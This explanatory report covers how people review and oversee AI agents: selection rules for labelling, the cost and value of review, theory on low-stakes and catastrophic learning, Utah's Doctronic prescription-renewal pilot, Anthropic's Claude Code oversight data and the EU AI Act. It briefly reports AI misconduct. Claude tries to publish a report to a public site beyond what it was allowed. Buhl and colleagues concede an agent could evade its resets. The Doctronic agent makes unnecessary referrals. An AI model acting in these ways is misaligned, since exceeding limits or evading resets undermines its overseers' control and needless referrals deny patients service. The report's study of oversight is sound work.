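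Liu, Li and Klinkner tested four agents on database queries, crafting puzzles, command-line tasks and simulated retail service. Success rates rose in all 16 combinations of agent and task, by an average of 8.3 percentage points after one round. The average gain was 11.7 points when the best of ten rounds was chosen for each combination, but this probably overstates the improvement because results also varied by chance between rounds.

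The evidence on the selection rule is mixed. In one set of comparisons, the outcome-based rule raised success by 12.5 percentage points, against 8.2 for random selection and 6.8 for choosing the decisions on which the agent's actions varied most. Under the final testing procedure, however, the researchers couldn't distinguish the rules after one round, and they concluded that the ranking made little difference to training. The outcome-based score was more useful for deciding which live tasks to refer to an expert.

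The expert was Claude Opus, so the study doesn't show whether people would write equally good rules. The method also misses errors that the agent repeats in every attempt. If the retailer's agent counts from the purchase date in all eight attempts, the decision gets no score because there is no variation to measure, even though every refusal is wrong. Ensembles can also miss an error if their members all learn it from the same labels.

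*Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) tested a simpler approach with human reviewers. Its software looks, without an AI model, for signs such as a customer rephrasing a request, a failed tool call, an agent repeating an action or a customer saying that something worked. Three experts reviewed 300 simulated airline and retail runs without knowing how the software had chosen them, and judged whether each would give a developer at least one plausible idea for improving the agent.

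| How the runs were chosen | Informative runs | Informative among failed runs | Informative among successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 76% | 41% |
| At least 10 customer messages | 74% | 84% | 50% |
| Signals | 82% | 96% | 67% |

The signals also found more informative runs among the successes, so they did more than pick out failures. At $20 a review, each informative run would cost the retailer about $24 with signals and $37 with random selection. But the reviewers agreed only moderately about which runs were informative, and 37% of the randomly selected runs had failed, compared with 2% of the retailer's. Nobody trained an agent on the selected runs, so we don't know whether the extra informative runs would have improved it.

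Reading time could also reduce the advantage. If a rule finds 40% more informative runs by favouring long ones, but each run takes 40% longer to read, reviewers find informative runs no faster. The retailer should compare selection rules by how much reviewers learn per hour, which none of these studies measured.

### How often to review, and what to target

The evidence is stronger for fresh labels than for any particular selection rule. Fresh labels help in theory and in several kinds of experiment, while targeting has given large gains, no gain and occasionally losses, including on some of the 2017 game and robot tasks. If the retailer can make only one improvement, it should spread its reviews over time and keep updating the reward model, rather than collect one large, carefully chosen set of labels.

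The model doesn't need to update after every few labels. Xu and colleagues found that labelling in several batches raised accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points compared with labelling everything at once, but smaller batches brought no clear further benefit. They recommend about two batches for a fixed budget. Shen and colleagues had better results with smaller batches, but their reward model took only minutes to retrain.

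With 1,000 reviews a week, or 500 pairs, the retailer could refit its reward model every week and use it to choose the next week's runs. It could release new versions of the agent less often, because each release needs testing and makes earlier measurements less relevant. Between releases, reviewers could read runs that the newest version produces in a test system, so that their labels stay current as training continues.

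Targeting reviews is still worth trying when a review costs $20 and selecting a run costs cents. hamel.dev's *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* advises teams to explore broadly at first, rely more on signals as they learn what goes wrong, and keep some random runs in every batch. Each kind of signal misses some problems. Selecting runs with complaints misses those that customers don't report, and a model that flags likely failures favours the kinds it already recognises.

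A reasonable starting point is to choose half of the runs reviewed for training at random and half using simple signals, with a limit on how many come from any one kind of case. The random half can reveal mistakes the agent makes consistently, which selection rules based on disagreement tend to miss.

The retailer can test a more elaborate rule on labels it already has. After ten weeks of random reviews it would have 5,000 labelled pairs. It could set aside 1,000 for testing, use the rule to select 2,000 of the other 4,000 without looking at their labels, and separately draw 2,000 at random from the same 4,000. If a reward model trained on the rule's selection doesn't predict the test labels better than one trained on the random sample, the retailer has little reason to use the rule.

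## Why is review concentrated on high-stakes uses?

Teams concentrate human review on high-stakes uses because they have to stop a disastrous mistake before it happens, whereas they can correct a minor one afterwards. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2021 that if no small number of decisions matters much, developers can keep reviewing an agent's work and retraining it, and their total losses will grow more slowly than the amount of work it does. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds on this argument to sketch how a company might one day justify letting an AI agent do its research.

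### When no single decision matters much

The argument compares the agent with an aligned one, meaning an agent that makes the decisions its developers would want. The difference in total value between the two is at most a constant multiple of:

ρ × k × √T

T is the number of decisions. ρ is the largest loss that any one decision can cause, assuming that an aligned agent makes all the later ones. k is the delay, measured in decisions, before training on one decision can affect the agent.

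Suppose the retailer retrains its agent every week, so that each week's work counts as one decision. An agent that got every case wrong, at $50 a case, would lose $5 million a week. Over a year, ρ is $5 million, k is 1 and T is 52, so the formula gives a worst-case loss of $36 million, compared with $260 million if the agent never improved. Over four years the worst case is $72 million, which is twice the loss for four times the work, so the average loss per week halves. The retailer's actual agent fails on 2% of cases and loses about $100,000 a week.

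The proof starts with an aligned agent handling all T decisions, then replaces it with the real agent on the first decision, then on the first two, and so on. Each change adds the loss from one decision, which is at most ρ. After T changes the real agent handles every decision, so the total loss is the sum of the losses from single decisions.

The second step uses a standard result about learning from a stream of examples. Training adjusts the agent by a step of size η after each of T decisions. Small steps make the agent slow to correct its mistakes, which adds a loss proportional to 1/η. Large steps make it overreact to individual cases, which adds a loss proportional to η per decision, or ηT in total. Ignoring constants, the combined loss is 1/η + ηT, which is smallest when η is 1/√T, where it equals 2√T.

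Training needs only an estimate of the loss that is right on average, so reviewers can check a random sample of decisions instead of every one. A smaller sample gives a noisier estimate.

One of the argument's two strong assumptions is that losses are convex, which roughly means that every small improvement leads towards the best possible agent and training can't get stuck on the way. This isn't true of neural networks. Christiano thought they would probably behave similarly, but had no proof.

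The other assumption is a perfect objective, meaning that the training signal always rewards the right decision. Buhl and colleagues give a version without it:

ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε′ × T

Here ε′ is the share of decisions that the agent would still get wrong even after the best possible training on the imperfect signal. The new term grows in proportion to T, so retraining never reduces it. If the retailer's reviewers misread the returns policy and approve the wrong decision in 1% of cases, the agent will learn their mistake and cost the retailer $50,000 a week for as long as the reviewers keep making it.

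### When one decision can be disastrous

Suppose the retailer is worth $1 billion and lets its agent make a payment that could bankrupt the company. Now ρ is $1 billion, so the formula allows a loss of at least $1 billion. This guarantee is worthless, because it would still hold if the agent bankrupted the company on the first day. More frequent retraining wouldn't help, because the company would be bankrupt before it could retrain the agent.

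*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most guarantees of this kind concern the average loss per decision, and that an irreparable loss can look negligible when averaged over enough decisions. The paper therefore uses the chance of getting through every decision without a catastrophe, which is the product of the chances for each one. An agent that is 99.99% safe on each decision has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of making 100,000 decisions without a catastrophe.

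In one theoretical model, an agent can ask a mentor what to do. An agent that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions is provably almost certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many kinds, where advice about one kind reveals nothing about the others. An agent that seldom asks has to guess in most of them, and the small risks accumulate.

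The result is better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern the agent can learn, and if an action that is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. The agent can then ask for help only when a situation is unfamiliar. As it makes more decisions, both its extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of decisions it asks about approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the same rule to agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings.

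However, the share of decisions the agent asks about is only guaranteed to fall very slowly. If one number can describe each situation, Plaut and colleagues' bound implies that the agent must make about 64 times as many decisions to halve that share. If it takes ten numbers, the agent must make about 4 trillion times as many. Real agents may do much better than this worst case, but the theory gives the retailer little reason to expect to stop supervising dangerous decisions soon.

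### How many bad runs happen before a reviewer sees one

Sampling adds another delay, because the retailer can't correct a fault until a reviewer has seen it. If people review a random share s of runs, each bad run has a chance s of being the one that reveals the fault. The average number of bad runs up to and including the first one reviewed is therefore:

1 / s

When reviewers sample 1% of runs, a fault produces 100 bad runs on average before they see one, however rare the fault is. A rarer fault only takes longer to reach that number. At the retailer, a fault that affects 1 run in 100 produces 100 bad runs in less than a day, while one that affects 1 in 10,000 takes ten weeks.

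Reviewers also miss things. Suppose the retailer gives its reviewers specific questions to check, and this raises the share of faults they notice from 60% to 70%. The average is then 1/(0.01 × 0.7), or about 143 bad runs. The cost depends on how much each bad run costs:

| Share of runs reviewed afterwards | Average bad runs until a reviewer notices one | Cost at $50 each | Cost at $100,000 each |
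|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 143 | $7,100 | $14.3 million |
| 10% | 14 | $710 | $1.4 million |
| 100% | 1.4 | $71 | $143,000 |

Reviewing a 1% sample of runs is good enough when an error costs $50, but far too little when an error costs $100,000. Even reviewing every run afterwards would not prevent the first $100,000 error.

The fault also continues until someone fixes it. If it affects 1,000 runs a week and the repair takes a week, it will harm another 1,000 customers after the reviewer notices it, compared with 143 before. The retailer would therefore gain more from repairing common faults faster than from reviewing a larger sample. But when a fault affects only 10 runs a week, most of the damage happens before anyone notices it.

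### What a caught mistake is worth

A review can save money by catching a mistake in the run being reviewed, or by teaching the retailer how to prevent mistakes in other runs. It is best to value these separately. The value of catching is:

chance of failure × avoidable loss × chance of catching it

If the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong and each error costs $50, reviewing a refund is worth 0.02 × $50 × 0.7, or $0.70, which is less than the $20 the review costs. Suppose the retailer's agent also makes supplier payments of about $100,000 and sends 0.1% of them to the wrong account. Checking a payment before it goes out is worth 0.001 × $100,000 × 0.7, or $70. That is 100 times as much as reviewing a refund, even though the agent is 20 times less likely to get a payment wrong.

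The same formula gives the failure rate above which a $20 review pays for itself by catching alone:

| Avoidable loss | Failure rate at which a review pays |
|---|---|
| $50 | 57% |
| $1,000 | 2.9% |
| $10,000 | 0.29% |
| $100,000 | 0.029% |

Manufacturers use a similar calculation for incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains a rule from the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming, which is to inspect every part if the defect rate is higher than the cost of inspecting a part divided by the cost of a defect, and otherwise to inspect none. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent 30 cents testing each circuit, and a faulty circuit cost $30 to fix. Testing would have saved money if more than 1% of circuits were faulty, but only 0.015% were. Each television had 60 circuits, so the company was wasting almost $18 per set.

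The rule is to inspect every part or none, because every part carries the same risk. If inspecting one part saves money, so does inspecting the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) reaches the same result for agents' actions, except for errors that spread from one action to others.

Reviewers can make things worse as well as better. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, allows for this in a rule for deciding when a person should check data that software has read from an invoice or bank statement. A person should check it if:

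chance it is correct < 1 − reviewer's remaining error rate − (review cost / loss from an error)

When an error would cost $100,000, a $20 review costs only 0.0002 times as much, so the reviewer's error rate matters much more than the reviewer's pay. Needless interruptions also add to the cost of review. If the retailer's reviewers block 3% of good payments and each delay costs $500, the average cost of a review rises by about $15, to $35. Reviewing a payment is still worthwhile at that cost, but it wouldn't be if each delay cost $2,000.

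### What a lesson is worth

The $0.70 calculation leaves out the main reason for reviewing refunds. Suppose the retailer spends $10,000 on 500 reviews, and what it learns from them reduces the refund failure rate from 2% to 1.5%. The agent then makes 500 fewer errors a week, which saves $25,000 every week until the agent or the policy changes. In general:

value of learning = fall in failure rate × cases a week × loss per error × weeks the improvement lasts

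The assumed improvement may be optimistic, but the reviews would pay for themselves with a much smaller one. If the improvement lasts ten weeks, it needs to prevent only 20 errors a week, which would reduce the failure rate from 2% to 1.98%. At the same 2% failure rate, a shop with 1,000 cases a week has only 20 failures a week, so the same reviews would have to eliminate all of them to pay for themselves.

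Learning also explains why reviewing only some runs can make sense, despite Deming's rule. The first few hundred reviews reveal the common faults, and later ones mostly find the same faults again. The retailer might keep gaining from its second or third batch of 500 reviews, but not enough to justify spending $2 million a week to review everything. Deming made a related exception to his rule, saying that a company that stops inspecting a supplier's parts should still check enough of them to know that the defect rate is stable.

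### Approve, sample or leave alone

Together, the two values suggest a different policy for each kind of work. The table adds a third agent, which writes up the retailer's internal meetings.

| Work | Cases a week | Failure rate | Cost of an error | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier payments | 200 | 0.1% | $100,000 | Approve every payment before it goes out |
| Refunds | 100,000 | 2% | $50 | Review a sample afterwards |
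| Meeting notes | 300 | 4% | $5 | No regular human review |

Reviewing all 200 payments costs $4,000 a week and prevents an average of $14,000 in losses. Sampling them would be nearly useless because the agent sends a payment to the wrong account only about once in five weeks. With a 1% sample, a reviewer would see one of these errors every ten years or so on average.

Catching a single refund error costs more than the error itself, but there are so many refund cases that small improvements to the agent add up. An agent that made no errors in meeting notes would save the retailer only $60 a week, the price of three reviews, so the retailer can wait for staff to complain instead of paying for reviews.

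The average loss is a poor guide when a single mistake would ruin the company. Suppose a payment has a 1 in 10 million chance of going wrong and losing $50 million. The average loss is $5 a payment, which is less than the cost of a $20 review. But a firm with $20 million in reserve couldn't survive a $50 million loss, so it shouldn't treat that risk like a million separate $50 refund errors. Capping the amount the agent can pay would be better than review, because it removes the risk without relying on a reviewer.

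### Reversibility

The loss in these calculations is the part that a review can still prevent, which depends on when the review happens. If the retailer checks a $100,000 payment a day after it goes out, the bank may be able to recover only a fifth of the money. The value of the check then falls from $70 to $14, which is less than the check costs. If the bank could recover everything, checking the next day would be as good as checking beforehand, and the agent wouldn't have to wait.

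Reversibility is a common criterion for human approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, lists it among the factors that determine an agent's risk and recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly recommends letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions while people review those that are irreversible, unusual or likely to have a large effect.

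Few agent actions seem to be irreversible. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its model Claude to classify 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the same were true of the retailer's agent, which takes about 30 steps in each of 100,000 cases a week, 24,000 steps a week would be irreversible. Approving those at a minute each would take ten full-time staff, compared with 1,250 to approve every step.

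Ten people may still be too many, because most irreversible steps are harmless. Sending an email to a customer, one of Anthropic's examples, usually matters very little. The retailer should ask for approval only when a step is both hard to undo and damaging if wrong.

An error is reversible only if someone notices it in time. If a retailer keeps backups for 30 days, it can restore a deleted customer record within that time, but a 1% review sample will probably not include the deletion. The retailer can sometimes build in time to catch errors, for example by holding large payments for a day so that a reviewer can stop them.

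Buhl and colleagues rely on this kind of design in their research example. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back a report after a fixed period such as 12 hours, and then restarts from a clean state. This is meant to ensure that the agent would need to take many bad actions within one period to do serious harm. They concede that an agent could defeat this by coordinating across periods or interfering with the resets.

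### If the stakes are misjudged

Concentrating review on high-stakes uses requires knowing the stakes in advance, but an ordinary task can become dangerous partway through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. Someone classifying the task beforehand would probably have called it low-risk.

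Assessing each action is therefore safer than assessing each task. An automated check stopped the upload because of where the report was going, and the retailer could similarly require approval for any payment to a new account, whatever task the agent was doing. Limits on what the agent can do also help, because they hold even when nobody has foreseen the problem. For example, a $500 refund limit caps what the retailer can lose in refunds on a misjudged case.

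### Small harms that add up

Many low-stakes decisions can add up to great harm. Christiano himself raised this problem with the low-stakes argument. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that no single AI decision could change much. Things could still get steadily worse through thousands of small changes if people couldn't understand what each one was doing. If the argument holds, people will have time to correct the agent, but they can use that time only if they recognise the harm.

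Suppose the retailer's agent makes a rounding error that leaves every refund 20 cents short. Reviewers who notice will probably consider it trivial and approve the run. Over a year, the agent will underpay customers by about $1 million. More reviews of the same kind wouldn't help, because reviewers have already seen the error and accepted it.

The remedy is to add up what reviewers find across runs as well as judging each run. If they recorded the amount owed and the amount paid in 1,000 random cases, the average shortfall would be obvious within a week. This works for measurable harms but is much harder for something like a gradual loss of customers' trust. Buhl and colleagues say they are still working on errors that are harmful only in combination.

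### When approval doesn't stop the mistake

Approval before an action prevents harm only if the person approving it pays attention. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers swapped a clearly dangerous command into one permission request. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it, and the rejection rate fell as testers saw more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

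If the retailer's payment reviewers were that careless, a check would be worth $13.60 instead of $70, less than its cost. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these requests with the classifier. But Anthropic's data from ordinary use also suggests that people approve routine requests without much thought. Users rejected only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans Claude presented. The retailer should therefore ask for approval rarely, and at points where there is a real decision to make.

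A good automated check further reduces the value of human approval. If it stopped 89% of the retailer's misdirected payments, and people still caught 70% of the errors it missed, reviewing one of the remaining payments would be worth at most $7.70. A $20 review would then be worth its cost only for payments above about $260,000. People might catch far fewer errors than that. In Anthropic's test, the testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Better automation should therefore concentrate human approval on even higher stakes, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

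### Risks that nobody has listed

Reviewers who check only where they expect trouble won't find trouble elsewhere. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faces this problem when it chooses which tax returns to audit. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS aims most audits at returns that look suspicious, but also audits about 15,000 a year chosen at random within groups of taxpayers. The random audits reveal new kinds of non-compliance and provide training data for a model that helps choose the targeted ones.

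Henderson and colleagues used past audits to test other ways of choosing which tax returns to audit. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered plenty of money, but it gave a badly biased estimate of how much tax people underpay overall. Adding even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias. A method they designed, which gives riskier returns a higher but known chance of an audit, removed the bias and recovered a comparable amount, although its estimates varied more. The drawback of random audits is that they burden many people who have done nothing wrong. For the retailer, the equivalent drawback is the time reviewers spend, since a customer needn't know that someone has read the case.

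The retailer can use the 1/s result to decide how much random review it needs. If it moved 800 of its 1,000 weekly reviews to cases it already considered risky, only 0.2% of runs would get a random review. An unexpected fault outside those cases would then cause an average of 714 bad runs before a reviewer noticed it, instead of 143. At $50 per bad run, the average loss would be about $36,000 instead of $7,100. If the retailer were willing to accept an average loss of $20,000 from a new fault, it would need about 360 random reviews a week and could use the other 640 where it expected the most costly mistakes.

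## What is reviewed in practice where mistakes are costly?

The best-documented case of reducing human review in stages comes from Utah, where an AI agent renews prescriptions. The state has let the company Doctronic run the agent since January 2026, waiving the rule that only licensed professionals may prescribe. The stakes vary widely because the agent can renew about 190 medicines, including hay fever tablets and blood thinners.

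### Prescription renewals in Utah

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The agent checks the prescription against a pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It then either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. The agreement bars it from starting a new medicine, changing a treatment or handling controlled substances.

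Human review decreases in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and referred cases every quarter |

An automated judge also rates every conversation, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any time.

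The second phase reduces safety less than it might seem to, because doctors still see every mistake. A doctor who notices a problem the next day can often contact the patient before much of a 90-day supply is gone. This delayed review works for medicines that do harm slowly, but not for a drug that is dangerous from the first dose. The third phase reduces safety far more, because at least nine out of ten renewals go unread.

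Accounts differ on what the 250 refers to. In the agreement and the commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), it is a number of patients. Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors must review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so counting by class would require at least 2,250 reviews. It would also be much safer, because if the first 250 patients were spread evenly over 190 medicines, doctors would see little more than one patient for each medicine before the agent began to work without prior approval.

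The pilot has moved slowly. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that it was still in the first phase after seven months. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites data that journalists obtained from the state, which show that the agent had received 2,317 requests by the end of September and completed fewer than 600 of them. If the threshold of 250 applies to each class, at most two classes could have reached it by then.

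### What the doctors found

Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the agent's recommendations in the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

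The 97% makes the agent look better than the 91% does because second doctors saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so they could overturn objections but not approvals. If second doctors had read every case and also questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have questioned 3% and each would have questioned another 6% alone. They would then both have approved only 85%.

By the same estimate, two doctors would agree about 88% of the time. This fits the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for its medical board, which report that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as with one another. Much of the disagreement may therefore reflect normal differences between doctors, so an agreement rate provides little information about safety unless somebody examines the disagreements.

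Doctronic examined the reported disagreements using a published scale for medical risk. After about three months, it had rated all of them between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's status page for the pilot. Later figures reported by Nonalgorithmic are less reassuring. They include 13 renewals that raised safety concerns and on which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the agent. If these 13 were among the completed requests, which numbered fewer than 600, they made up more than 2% of the total.

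Doctronic also reports no adverse events. With fewer than 600 renewals, the true rate of harm could still be 1 in 200, even if the company heard about every harmed patient.

The reviewers were also limited to the information the agent had gathered for each renewal. Some asked for a missing blood test, but they couldn't notice a warning in a record that nobody had retrieved. Nonalgorithmic cites a commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine* which points out that public documents don't show that the agent can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. An independent reviewer given the same information would also miss such a warning. The state has begun an outside check of the results by ten volunteer clinicians, which would be more informative if they could see patients' full records.

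### How many clean reviews would be enough?

If doctors reviewed 250 renewals and found nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Another 1,000 clean reviews would lower that limit to 0.24%. These figures assume that the reviewers miss nothing and that later patients resemble the earlier ones.

Whether 0.24% is low enough depends on the drug. For an allergy tablet it probably is, since most wrong renewals would do little harm. For a blood thinner, which can be dangerous for a patient who has developed a stomach ulcer, the state might want to know that serious errors affect fewer than 1 renewal in 1,000. That would take about 3,000 reviews of blood thinner renewals with no serious errors found. Requiring 250 reviews for every drug class is easy to administer, but that is more than some drugs need or too few for others.

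The retailer can apply the same reasoning to its supplier payments. If the agent sends 1 payment in 1,000 to the wrong account, the first 250 reviews have a 78% chance of all being clean, and the first 1,250 have a 29% chance. To show that the error rate is below 0.029%, the level below which a $20 review costs more than it saves, the retailer would need about 10,000 clean reviews. That would take a year at 200 payments a week, whereas Utah's schedule would have ended prior approval in the second week.

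The pilot's reviews have already found disagreements. If two doctors would question 3% of renewals, the state has to decide whether such disagreements are acceptable, and no sample size can settle that. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure at each phase but sets no passing scores. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says only that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before each new phase. This lets officials weigh the seriousness of each disagreement, but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the agent has passed. A better rule would set a maximum rate of serious errors for each class of drug before the results came in.

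The later phases may also provide less evidence than planned. According to Fierce Healthcare, the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. With 100 second-phase reviews instead of 1,000, finding no errors in either phase would rule out only error rates above about 0.9%.

The third phase sets a review rate of 5% to 10%, although precision depends on the number of reviews. Up to September, the agent completed an average of fewer than 70 renewals a month, so that rate would produce between three and seven reviews a month. Even at 10%, collecting 300 reviews would take almost four years. The volume will presumably grow if patients no longer have to wait for a doctor, but a minimum number of reviews a month would be safer than a percentage.

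### Why the company wants less review

Patients pay $4 per renewal, which Doctronic says covers the cost of checking identities and retrieving records, according to Medical Economics. If a doctor took two minutes per review at an assumed $150 an hour, each review would cost $5, more than the patient pays. Reviewing 10% of renewals would cost an average of 50 cents per renewal. The company therefore has a strong financial reason to reach the third phase, which is an argument for having someone else decide when it does.

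The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that every refill requires a clinical decision and patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state declined because doctors were still approving every renewal, and pointed out that it can change or cancel the programme at any time. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is independently validated evidence that they are safe.

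Doctronic's best reply is in its proposal to the state, which argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, whereas the agent asks the same safety questions each time. The proposal also points to the harm done when people run out of medicine. These are reasonable points, but the pilot has no comparison group, so its results can't show whether the agent makes more or fewer mistakes than the doctors it would replace. It would help to have reviewers judge a mixture of the agent's renewals and clinicians' renewals without knowing which were which.

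The reviews also showed that the agent was sometimes too cautious. It referred 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals unnecessary, or about 9% of all cases. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of them. State officials, however, considered overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome", according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

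Such tuning would weaken the evidence the company has collected. The first reviews covered an agent that passed difficult cases to doctors. If the agent starts approving some of those cases itself, it will make decisions that are likely to be harder and that hardly appear among the earlier approvals. TechTarget also cites a warning from Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, that companies may significantly change an AI system after its adoption without the same scrutiny. The retailer could guard against this by going back to reviewing every decision on the kinds of cases a new version has started to handle, while continuing to sample the rest.

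Utah appears to follow a similar principle when it allows a new kind of decision. In October 2026 it authorised an AI system to write first prescriptions for acne. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must review every case.

### How people supervise general-purpose agents

General-purpose agents have no equivalent schedule, and users do most of the supervision themselves. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes the original arrangement in its coding agent, Claude Code, which could read files freely but had to ask before changing code or systems. Users could give it standing permission for routine tasks. Anthropic has since made an automated check the default.

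In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents in use, newer users under the older arrangement let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work from the user's instruction until it stops.

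Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. The study counts how often users stepped in, so it can't be used to tell how many mistakes they let through.

Interruptions would make a poor training signal unless they were sorted by reason. In a sample of 500,000, only 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. A developer who treated every interruption as negative feedback would sometimes penalise the agent for helping quickly.

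Among Anthropic's other customers, who build their own agents on its models, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way. This is an upper limit because Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Approving every step is less practical on a long task, so the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot may get the least human attention.

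Most of this work carried little risk, and almost half of it was software engineering. The riskier groups of actions included retrieving patients' medical records and deploying fixes to live web applications. Anthropic couldn't always tell whether such actions were real, and suspects many of those that looked most dangerous were security tests.

The agent's own questions are another form of oversight. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. These questions work somewhat like the referrals in Utah and have the same weakness, since an agent won't ask about a mistake it hasn't recognised. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

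### What privacy keeps out of the sample

Anthropic's privacy rules barred its researchers from reading the customer data behind these figures. They saw only groups of similar tool calls, sorted by Claude, and validated the classifications against internal data where they could. To protect customers, the system also hides any group that involves too few of them, so the researchers can't see the rare uses where an unfamiliar fault might first appear.

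The researchers also couldn't connect separate requests from the same customer's agent into a full run. They could see that an agent had sent an email, for example, but not whether a person had approved it elsewhere or whether it was the tenth wrong email in a row. A reviewer who sees only separate requests can judge single actions but can't find the step that caused a failure.

Utah handles privacy differently, by requiring Doctronic to remove anything that identifies the patient from the monthly reports it sends the state. Each report contains excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases. Officials can read real cases, but only the parts the company includes. A regulator that wanted a stronger check could choose the cases itself and have clinicians read the full records under a duty of confidentiality.

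Providers of consumer assistants usually tell users about human review and let them opt out. In 2025, Google told users of its Gemini assistant that human reviewers, including outside contractors, read some of their conversations, and advised them not to enter anything confidential. It separated reviewed conversations from the user's account and kept them for up to three years, even if the user deleted their history. Turning off the activity setting kept future conversations out of human review unless the user sent feedback. Google did not state in its notice what share of conversations reviewers read.

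An opt-out makes the sample less representative. Suppose 30% of the retailer's customers opt out of human review, and the agent fails on 4% of their cases but 2% of the others. Reviewers would measure a failure rate of 2% when the true rate is 2.6%, and weighting can't correct the error. If its privacy terms allow it, the retailer could have an automated judge rate all the cases and compare the two groups, but it would have to assume that the judge is equally accurate on both.

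A warning not to share confidential information has a similar effect. Careful users will leave out medical or financial details, so reviewers may see fewer situations where a mistake would be serious.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Three of its articles concern human oversight and monitoring after release.

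Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The degree of oversight should match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the system's logs, which reviewers can sample, for at least six months.

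Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act.

None of these articles requires people to review a sample of past decisions, or sets a share or number to review. The Act permits sampled review, which would be a natural part of the monitoring under Article 72. Sampled review alone probably wouldn't satisfy Article 14, because a person who reads 1% of decisions a week later can't override the other 99%. The Act is stricter when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

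These duties were due to begin in August 2026. Amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

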